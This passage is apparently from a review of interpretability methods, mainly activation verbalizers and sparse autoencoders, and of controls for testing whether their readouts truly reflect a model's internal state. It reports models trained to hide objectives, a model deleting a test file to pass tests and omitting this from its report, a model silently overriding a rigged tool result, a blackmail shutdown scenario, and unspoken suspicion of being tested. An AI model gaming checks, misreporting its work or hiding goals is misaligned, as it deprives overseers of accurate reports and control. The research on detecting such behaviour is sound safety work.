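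Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model (mainly Gemma-2-2B) and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. In one baseline, they fixed the directions at random. In another, they fixed the encoder. In the mildest baseline, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

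In their main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for labels and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. When a single feature had to identify something like a text's topic or sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. At editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

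Most of the closest matches, though, come from the mildest baseline, which left room for a lot of learning because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder could learn freely. With fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. With a fixed encoder, only about 30 percent of features had labels that scored above 0.7. So the metrics can detect a severely damaged autoencoder, but they don't reliably distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

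Selection can also affect the single-feature test, in which researchers pick the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features to choose from, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with so many, some will match any concept by chance. Among the best-scoring features of the partly random autoencoders, they found labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A selection of these features would look like evidence that the autoencoder was well trained.

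They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and leave open whether the method itself works. A new design that clearly beat the baselines would have better evidence in its favour.

### What information survives in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also applied null tests to probes, using 100 random versions of each model. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions, although later layers showed a rising trend. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random versions.

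The other layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar. A review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and the word can remain identifiable after passing through random layers. In a test on place names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, a probe still accounted for 38 percent. With the trained layers, the figure was significantly higher.

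Comparing a probe's results on the target model with its results on a random, untrained network helps to separate two possible sources of a readout, the input text and the model's own processing. If the probe does equally well on both, its success may come from words that anyone could read in the input. Comparing with chance can't separate these sources, because a probe will also beat chance on an untrained network that passes the words along.

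Random networks are a less suitable null for verbalizers. A verbalizer trained on a real model's activations might write nonsense when given a random network's activations only because they differ from those it was trained on. Real activations from an unrelated text, like those Jo used to find an oracle's preference for "drive", make a fairer comparison.

### Blinding the labellers and graders

Judges who knew nothing about facilitated communication scored the answers in Wheeler's picture tests. The equivalent in interpretability is to give the people or models that label and grade no information about which answer the analyst wants.

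| Role | What they receive | What they should not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller | Passages and activations under a code number | Whether the network is trained or random, which layer it is, what the analyst suspects |
| Grader | A label and a mixture of passages | Which passages are active, whether the label belongs to this feature or another |
| Analyst | Scores by code number | Which code numbers belong to the null cases, until the scores are final |

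A researcher who suspects a model of deception will more readily read deception into ambiguous passages. If features from a random network are mixed in under code numbers, the researcher will label some of those "deception" too, and these labels can be counted. The passages should be chosen by a fixed rule that includes weak activations as well as strong ones.

Giving the grader some labels from other features exposes vague ones, because a label like "nouns found in various contexts" will score about as well on the wrong feature as on the right one. Huang and colleagues made this comparison, and labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so their audit did detect real if imperfect matches. For longer descriptions, the grader can choose which of several passages a description belongs to, or answer questions using only the description, as Lek and colleagues' utility judge did.

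Using a language model as the grader doesn't make the grading blind. The wording of its instructions can convey the analyst's suspicion. In both studies of sparse autoencoders, the same kind of model wrote and scored the labels, so the writer and grader may share habits of phrasing that help the grader without making the labels clearer to anyone else. Repeating the scoring with a different model, or with a few people, would show how much these shared habits affect the scores.

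Blinding can also fail, because features from random networks tend to respond to single words and a grader might learn to recognize them. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess which network each feature came from and reporting how often they were right.

### What preregistration would fix

Preregistering a study means publishing its plan before seeing the results. For a readout, the plan would specify the target model, the texts, the layer and the position. It would also include the exact wording of any question to a verbalizer, how many times the verbalizer will run, and how to combine its outputs. For feature labels, it would state how the analyst will select features and passages, and which features to exclude as inactive. It would also specify the null test, the number of null runs, and what score would count against the claim.

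*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends something similar. Researchers should state which behaviour they want to explain, which forms of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They should report uncertainty and at least one null test, and say whether they claim that a model contains some information or that it uses that information. Many null tests take little compute. For example, researchers can shuffle labels or randomly rotate all the activations without retraining the target model.

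According to the paper, a researcher could still choose a set-up that favours a preferred explanation. Readers would at least see the choice. A plan also would not have fixed a test that used unsuitable images, such as the single digits that Yona and Greenfeld criticized.

The paper also exempts exploratory work, since researchers often don't know which layer or feature matters until they have looked. They can set aside half of their texts before they start and explore the other half freely. After writing down a label, a layer and a scoring rule, they can run the test once on the unread half.

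## Tests with known content placed inside the model

In the simplest message-passing test of facilitated communication, the experimenter showed the communicator an object while the facilitator was out of the room. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test by putting a concept, a secret word or a hidden goal into the target model, keeping it out of the input text and the verbalizer's training, and counting how often it appears in the readout. Because they chose the content, they know the right answer, which they rarely do for an ordinary activation. To rule out lucky guesses, they also need to know how often the same content appears in the readout when it isn't in the model.

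### Injecting a concept into the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) planted concepts in Claude models to test whether they can report on their own activations. The same model is both the target and the reader, so there is no separate verbalizer. To get a vector (a list of numbers) representing each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded the model's activation after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

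Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the vector to its activations while it answered. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. The vector might also push the model into writing about bread, and the model could then infer the injected concept from its own answer. To rule this out, Lindsey required the model to report the injection before mentioning the concept.

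Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a mismatched trial. Each model read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept at the sentence's tokens. Lindsey asked the model either to copy out the sentence or to name the word it was "thinking about", and every model did better than chance at both tasks. The sentence could not have supplied the word, because Lindsey had paired them at random.

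An injection can also change which words a model accepts as its own. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the bread vector earlier in the conversation, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Wegner's students made the opposite mistake when they credited their own answers to a silent partner.

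*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, and found that detecting an injection and naming it are separate abilities. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of its coherent answers, but it did not name the right concept in more than 14 percent at any layer. It named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75 percent of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The models seem to have detected something unusual and filled in a familiar word.

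Even correct names may not show that the model had identified the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen still detected it about as often. For injections in the later layers, however, it mentioned the concept much less than before. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, after about 43 words instead of 12 in one setting. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the continuing injection steers the model towards the concept as it writes. A researcher who wants to test whether the model can read its internal state should therefore stop injecting before the report begins.

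They also used control questions that resembled the real question more closely than Lindsey's did. In one of the settings where Qwen's detection looked most convincing, it answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than that, so there is still an effect, but the style of the question evidently produced some of the yes answers. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false positives across a range of prompts without injections, but that control cannot detect a bias that appears only during an injection.

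With a separate verbalizer, researchers can alter the target without steering the model that writes the report. Bazzani and Mossing injected 58 unrelated concepts, adapted from Lindsey's, into Qwen's activations one at a time at layer 12 and had an NLA describe the activation at layer 24. The layers in between had processed the altered state, so the NLA received the effects of the injection and not just the vector itself. They excluded xylophones because that vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones, which is like checking that the communicator in a facilitated communication test saw the object.

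The NLA named the concept more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, although it was trained only on layer 24. Part of the signal may have faded or changed form by layer 24. Concepts such as sugar and memories also turn up in descriptions of ordinary web pages, so the rate at which the NLA names them has to be compared with the rate for the same documents without an injection.

### Secret words

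Researchers can also fine-tune a target model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, even if a user asks directly.

Anthropic used this game to test activation oracles. As on PersonaQA, the oracles had been trained only on the original model, so they couldn't have memorised the secrets. In the Taboo test, the researchers took the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had given any hints. The other three tasks covered two other kinds of secret and one kind of harmful fine-tuning. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks. The exception was a task in which ordinary prompting could get the target to reveal its secret.

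An oracle might still guess a word that often appears in guessing games. The best control is to use many models with different secrets and count how often the readout for one names another's word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* includes this control, and also reduces the influence of the text by subtraction:

difference = fine-tuned model's activation − original model's activation

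Both models process the same text, so most of the text's contribution cancels out and the effect of the fine-tuning remains. The NLA had been trained on single activations, so the researchers first checked that it could describe combinations. They tested it on analogies, for example by adding the activations for "France" and "Rome" and subtracting the one for "Paris". When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions named the fourth word of the analogy ("Italy"), and almost none named the subtracted word. The success rate was nearly as high for analogies where the NLA never mentioned the answer when given the activation for the third word ("Rome") alone.

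For the main test, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used 20 secret words for each of four base models, with neutral prompts such as a request for a poem about rain. For most models, the secret word appeared far more often in descriptions of that model than in descriptions of other models. The main exception was the false positives for "book" described earlier. The most informative positions often came before the user's prompt, in the standard text that opens every conversation, so the NLA could name the word even though the target had not yet read a request or written anything.

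The researchers then trained the NLA further on six of the secret words and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9 to 36 percent. Most wrong words from the list stayed below 2 percent, although "snow" appeared in up to 13 percent of some other models' descriptions. The NLA had not simply learned to mention more nouns, since that would have raised false positives about as much. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 6 to 10 percent.

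Even after this training, the NLA rarely found "flag" or "flame". Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that a reading might fail because it is taken at the wrong layer or token, which could lead a researcher to wrongly conclude that the model had no secret. They tested 20 secret-word versions of a different Qwen model, with 100 prompts each, and found that six words, including "flag", were easier to recover from an early layer than from the layer the NLA was trained on. The secret word also appeared far more often in descriptions of the token that opens the assistant's turn than in descriptions of other tokens.

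The two studies score success differently. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* counts a success only if the exact secret word appears in the description. Bazzani and Mossing gave each description to Claude Opus 4.8, which made three guesses at the word. Under this looser rule, a description that mentions craters and tides can count as a success when the word is "moon". That is reasonable for testing whether the description contains useful information, but the word then comes from Claude rather than from the description.

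### Hidden objectives and auditing games

A broad change in behaviour is harder to recognize than a single word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* includes three models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. A language-model agent read the output of an interpretability method and described what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored its description from 1 to 5. The average was 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. An agent limited to sending the models up to five prompts averaged 1.80.

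The NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning, but they usually began with a genre, such as "Blog-style article tone". These genre labels recurred in nearly every description, and the agent took them for the main finding. Some of the missing points were therefore due to the agent's analysis rather than the NLA's failure to mention the subject.

In an auditing game, investigators try to identify an objective that someone else has trained into a model. Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model for such a game by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing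 so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this model to test NLAs.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original game. It could question the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It won only if its report established that the target knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

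Agents with the NLA could win without searching the training data. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, found chocolate in it, and read NLA descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The NLA added nothing when agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training. Those agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

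This is weaker evidence of authorship than the Taboo tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on ordinary text, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it had learned about the Oxford study too. If the activation conveyed only that a recipe contained chocolate, the verbalizer could have added the biases from its own memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer started with this knowledge and suggest that NLA training brought that knowledge out.

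That may be good enough for an auditor, because the target had learned about the study whichever model wrote the words. But it doesn't establish that the target was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe. In the NLA's favour, versions trained on a later layer, with the same starting knowledge, named individual biases but not reward models, so the choice of activation seems to matter. A direct test would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If it still mentioned reward models, that content would have come from the verbalizer itself.

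### Steps that the model computes without writing

A model that answers a maths problem immediately may still work out intermediate results inside its layers. These results make a natural test because they appear in neither the problem nor the answer. But the researcher has to infer what they were, unlike an experimenter who chose a secret word.

In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) gave three open models about 900 school competition problems and made them answer without writing any working. An NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer. When asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma-3-27B answered 2, and the NLA's description included the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer.

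Such clear examples were rare. Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems, and these are the results for their NLAs:

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly favoured | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
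| Hints of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The gap between right and wrong answers could mean that the models reasoned more coherently when they succeeded. But a verbalizer could also produce this gap by recovering the problem and the answer from the activation and inventing the steps between them, which is easier when the answer is right. Hu and Greenblatt could not rule this out. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make up descriptions from the problem alone. A single invented description usually scored lower on reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten matched it.

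An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave stronger evidence of invention. Given the activations from the problem text, it often wrote a convincing solution with the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases the solution could hardly be a record of Qwen's reasoning, so the oracle had probably solved the problem itself.

The released NLAs may also be too imprecise for this task. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. For all three models, the average activation across the versions was closer to the real activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. Gemma's NLA still detected some differences between prices, but Qwen2.5-7B's seemed to detect none.

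### Editing a readout and steering with the difference

A causal edit checks whether a state that the readout mentions affects what the target does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the couplet's rabbit into a mouse, they also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", so that the whole description fitted the new rhyme. They then steered the target at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

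Here h is the target's own activation, Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, and α sets the strength. Taking the difference removes much of the error that the two reconstructions share. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped writing "rabbit", but some of its new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit put "mouse" into the description, so the added vector might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this worry with a different example. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number, whereas it always gave an odd one without the line of code.

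In the NLA's descriptions, even numbers were rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" and added the resulting vector at one token, the bracket that closed the line of code. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. Making the model more likely to output the word "penalty" would not by itself produce an odd number, so the edit seems to have changed how the model represented the reward.

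However, the behaviour was fragile. How often Opus chose even numbers depended on the size of the reward, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through the public version of the model. A model close to switching answers may switch after many kinds of disturbance, and random vectors may not be a strict enough control.

Hu and Greenblatt found a case where a stricter control changed the conclusion. They asked Gemma for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561, the smallest Carmichael number (a composite number that passes a common test for primes). The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers. When Hu and Greenblatt edited out that mention and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

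Across 65 problems, steering with the problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to correct the answer, so a correction doesn't confirm the diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 also guessed the Carmichael mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without seeing the description.

Even a well-controlled edit gives little evidence about who wrote the description. Someone who guessed that the couplet would end with "rabbit" could write a description by hand, swap in "mouse", and use the reconstructor to get a similar vector. If the edit worked, it would support the guess about the target's plan, even though no verbalizer had read the activation. Message-passing tests and causal edits therefore measure different things, and a readout can pass one and fail the other.

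### How planted content differs from ordinary content

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task may leave unusually clear traces. Minder and colleagues reported such traces in activation differences. The Taboo results fit this finding, since the secret word was often readable before the conversation began. Ordinary facts may be harder to read, as the verbalizers' low scores on PersonaQA suggest. To make the secret-word test harder, researchers could mix the Taboo games with a lot of ordinary training data and see how quickly the readings get worse.

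Injected vectors can put the target into a state that no text would produce. An injection that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong makes the model write nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald calculated their detection rates from coherent answers only, so the rates leave out injections that made the answer incoherent. Replacing the target's activation with one from a different real text would be more natural. The researcher would still know what had changed, and the input text would still not reveal it.

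Tests can also use behavior a model shows without special training. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. They searched the NLA's descriptions for signs that Qwen represented the information as false, such as the phrase "mock license records". These signs appeared in only about 1 percent of descriptions when Qwen had not made anything up. The results varied too much between training runs to support comparisons between NLAs.

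Here the researchers know that the information is false, but not whether Qwen represents it as false. This test also needs a transcript-only baseline, because someone reading the transcript could see that the tool had failed, and readouts added nothing beyond the transcript in the CHIVE experiments.

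## Reading unspoken suspicion of being tested

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results are less informative if a model can distinguish a test from real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down. Nobody had planted these suspicions, so there was no known answer to check the readout against.

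One of Anthropic's tests checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Many people who read about Kyle would think the same, so the sentence could be the verbalizer's own reaction to the story.

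### How the measurement works

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then graded every description. If it graded even one of the 50 as showing awareness of an evaluation, the transcript counted as aware. NLA-measured awareness is the share of transcripts that count as aware.

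The grader had to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test of the model from those that only describe the task's format or subject. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them.

The distinction is fine. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions used to test AI models, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as aware and "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Both phrases describe a style of question. The first counted because it names a benchmark for AI models, even though it doesn't mention suspicion.

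With 50 descriptions per transcript, rare errors add up. If the NLA and grader together produced a false alarm in one description out of 1,000, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A check of 186 descriptions is too small to detect an error rate that low. The rule also counts a transcript as aware after a single mention, although the researchers advise putting more trust in claims that recur across tokens.

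### Evaluation and deployment transcripts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they varied conditions that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test. They first compared transcripts from 16 evaluations (seven of alignment and nine of capabilities) with transcripts of real use.

NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned a suspicion of being tested. Anthropic's post about the method gives rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. For ordinary conversations on claude.ai, the rate was below 1 percent. It was also low for real conversations that Anthropic flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards, so an unpleasant subject alone does not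 seem to produce the signal.

Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, a programming tool, two counted as aware of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The simpler explanation is that the NLA picked up this topic from the input text and the grader mistook it for suspicion, although Opus may have wondered whether it was in a test. Two transcripts are too few to show how often this happens, but SWE-bench and GPQA transcripts also contain plenty of text that looks like a test.

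The researchers treated the 4 percent rate for Claude Code as an approximate noise floor. That rate comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 13 percent. An evaluation with a rate of 6 percent is therefore hard to distinguish from this control, while one with a rate of 26 percent is clearly higher.

The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which Opus often wrote that it suspected a test, so it came closest to providing a way to check the NLA's readings. The NLA's descriptions indicated suspicion less often than Opus stated it openly. One reason is that the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from responses of several thousand, which will often miss the relevant passage. But even when they read tokens right next to the stated suspicion, the descriptions did not mention it. The NLA was evidently not just repeating nearby text, but it can also miss a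 suspicion that the model has just expressed.

### Steering and more realistic prompts

For the steering experiment, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt with a statement that the model was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. They then added or subtracted the difference at every layer while the model worked through six evaluations. Adding it raised NLA-measured awareness and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six evaluations, including those on which the model never mentioned a test.

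They also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had used only subtraction, on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model had shown almost no awareness of being tested even before steering. On the other three, both the NLA measure and the model's stated suspicions fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

A vector may change the model's behaviour for reasons other than its meaning, as in Hu and Greenblatt's maths problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, includes control vectors made from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Subtracting these also reduced how often the model said it suspected a test, in one case by about as much as subtracting the real vectors did. A general disturbance to the model is a less likely explanation for the Opus 4.6 results, because the measure rose when the researchers added the vector and fell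 when they subtracted it.

Like the earlier concept injections, the steering experiment shows that the NLA's descriptions can reflect content researchers put into the activations. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the description could have come directly from the vector. A vector made from a sentence about testing may represent the topic of testing as well as the belief that a test is under way.

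For the realism edits, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. One GPQA question originally listed four lettered options for the identity of a compound. In the new version, a user writes "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized" and asks which of the four it is. NLA-measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

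The rewritten question is less likely to make a model suspect a test, but it also has no lettered options and no longer reads like an exam. A readout that responded only to exam format would change in the same direction as one that tracked suspicion.

### What the three results establish

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, because the measure moved as predicted in all three experiments. They limit this conclusion to the direction of change. A rate of 20 percent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time, so they recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

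They considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but saw two problems: the question might prompt the model to combine clues it had not combined while answering, and the model might lie. They suggest that a verbalizer has less room to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation. It may still have enough, as in the example of the Irish user.

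Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. They object that none of the three experiments shows that this is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to all three. A person can likewise recognise the style of a driving-theory question without thinking they are taking the driving test.

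Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses another possibility, that the model recognises attempts at misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested. If so, it would also wonder this when real users attempt misuse. The low rate in real harmful conversations counts somewhat against this, at least as an explanation for most of the signal.

The experiments do rule out some possible sources of the word "evaluation" in a description:

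| Possible source | Do the experiments exclude it? |
| --- | --- |
| A fixed habit of the verbalizer or grader | Yes, as the main source. The rate changes with the transcripts and with steering. |
| A leading question | Yes. The verbalizer's fixed prompt does not mention tests. |
| The text of the evaluation | Only in the steering experiment, which left the prompts unchanged. The other two changed the text. |
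| The verbalizer's knowledge of benchmarks | No. An activation could carry the subject and layout of a question, and the verbalizer could add the name "GPQA". |
| A state of the target model that represents exam-like or artificial text | No. |

A stricter comparison would keep the format and change only the evidence about who is asking. For example, a student could paste a GPQA question, with its lettered options, into a long conversation about coursework. If the descriptions mentioned benchmarks just as often, the format would be the likely cause. A drop in those mentions would be better evidence that the readout follows the model's view of its situation, although the verbalizer could still be inferring the situation itself from the clues about coursework.

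### Two findings confirmed by other evidence

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 also produced readouts that researchers could check. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one case Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the response, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

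They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. So the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages regardless of the transcript.

The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. They later found training examples like this.

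These examples existed whether or not the NLA's descriptions were accurate. They are strong evidence for the explanation, and would have been equally strong if the idea had come from a lucky guess. They give less support to details in the descriptions, such as the claim that the model thought of the user as a Russian speaker.

In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's.

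The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was processing the original problem. The model's final answer drew on both the tool's result and, more strongly, the model's own earlier result.

The NLA had also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from but does not test the mention of deception, which matters more to a safety auditor and is as hard to verify as a suspicion of being tested.

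### How Anthropic used the readouts in later audits

Bazzani and Mossing say that NLAs are commonly used to audit models before release. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats a concept as solidly supported, despite the risk of confabulation, if the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially at several tokens. "Supported" here means that the activations represent the concept, which is a weaker claim than saying the model believes something.

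For Mythos Preview, Anthropic took its readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each response, instead of at random tokens. It removed transcripts whose scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the remaining turns in its automated audits, 83.0 percent showed no awareness of an evaluation, 9.4 percent were ambiguous and 7.6 percent showed awareness, most of it unspoken. In real Claude Code use, seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness, or roughly 0.3 percent. Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes, which would resemble the audits more closely.

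Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, and published four of them. In one, a user tries to buy enriched uranium through a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace. The model refuses without mentioning a test, while the verbalizer's output refers to a "safety evaluation context". But agreement in selected cases is limited evidence. Anthropic flagged the top 5 percent of probe scores, so both methods would have flagged some of the same transcripts even if they were unrelated.

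The Mythos Preview audit also looked for unspoken thoughts about graders, the programs or models that score a response during training. In one case, Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model deleted a test file and did not mention this in its final report. Descriptions at about 10 percent of tokens referred to a grader, and they included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

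Sparse autoencoder features suggested that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but none indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because its output mentioned a grader so often, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have a feature for graders. That may be right, but the mentions could also have come from the prompt, which told the model that most of its reward came from passing the tests. The verbalizer would then have repeated the idea at many tokens.

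Anthropic ran an NLA on tens of thousands of training episodes from Claude Opus 4.8, again reading 50 random tokens in each. In about 5 percent of episodes, a classifier found reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. The classifier also judged that 0.5 percent of all episodes involved attempts to exploit the grader, though this figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

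A false alarm in one out of 1,000 descriptions would be enough to produce the 5 percent. Training episodes are also in fact graded, so a verbalizer that recognised a typical training task could mention the grader from its own knowledge. The classifier was also based on Claude. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, warns that agreement between evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions.

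Anthropic gave these results less weight than the Mythos Preview readings. Other early experiments had given it some confidence that the NLA's references to a grader were not simply made up, but it was "not yet robustly confident" in the method and did not trust the exact rates. It published the results as a preliminary sign that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect when the model is thinking about its grader.

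## A blinded test for an activation readout, step by step

Each control described so far rules out some sources of a readout but not others. Swapping the activation shows whether the answer depends on it, but the verbalizer may still have filled in the fact from memory. A transcript-only baseline shows what a reader could have guessed, but not how the verbalizer got its answer. A researcher can close most of these gaps by running the controls together on the same items. The example in this section is invented, including its numbers.

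### The claim, the pairs and the question

Suppose a researcher trains a target model on made-up stories about 200 characters, each with a pet. Captain Rusk, a pirate, has a parrot, and Captain Vane, another pirate, has a hedgehog. The verbalizer began as a copy of this trained model, so its weights may also encode the stories.

Before running anything, the researcher writes down the claim that, when the target reads a sentence about a character, the verbalizer names that character's pet and gets this fact from the target's activation. The researcher also fixes the layer, the token, the wording of the question and the number of outputs (one per trial). The first animal mentioned counts as the answer. A researcher who can list the possible answers could instead compare the probabilities the verbalizer gives them, which Torrielli and colleagues found more accurate than free text. For free text,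 they found that agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated measure of confidence.

The researcher then writes 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in the name:

- Captain Rusk went home to feed his pet.
- Captain Vane went home to feed his pet.

The sentences mention feeding because a model may not retrieve a fact until the text makes it relevant. In every pair, one character has the pet most people would guess and the other has a surprising one. For example, one witch has a cat and another has a goat. The researcher asks the target directly about all 200 characters and replaces any pair in which the target gets a pet wrong.

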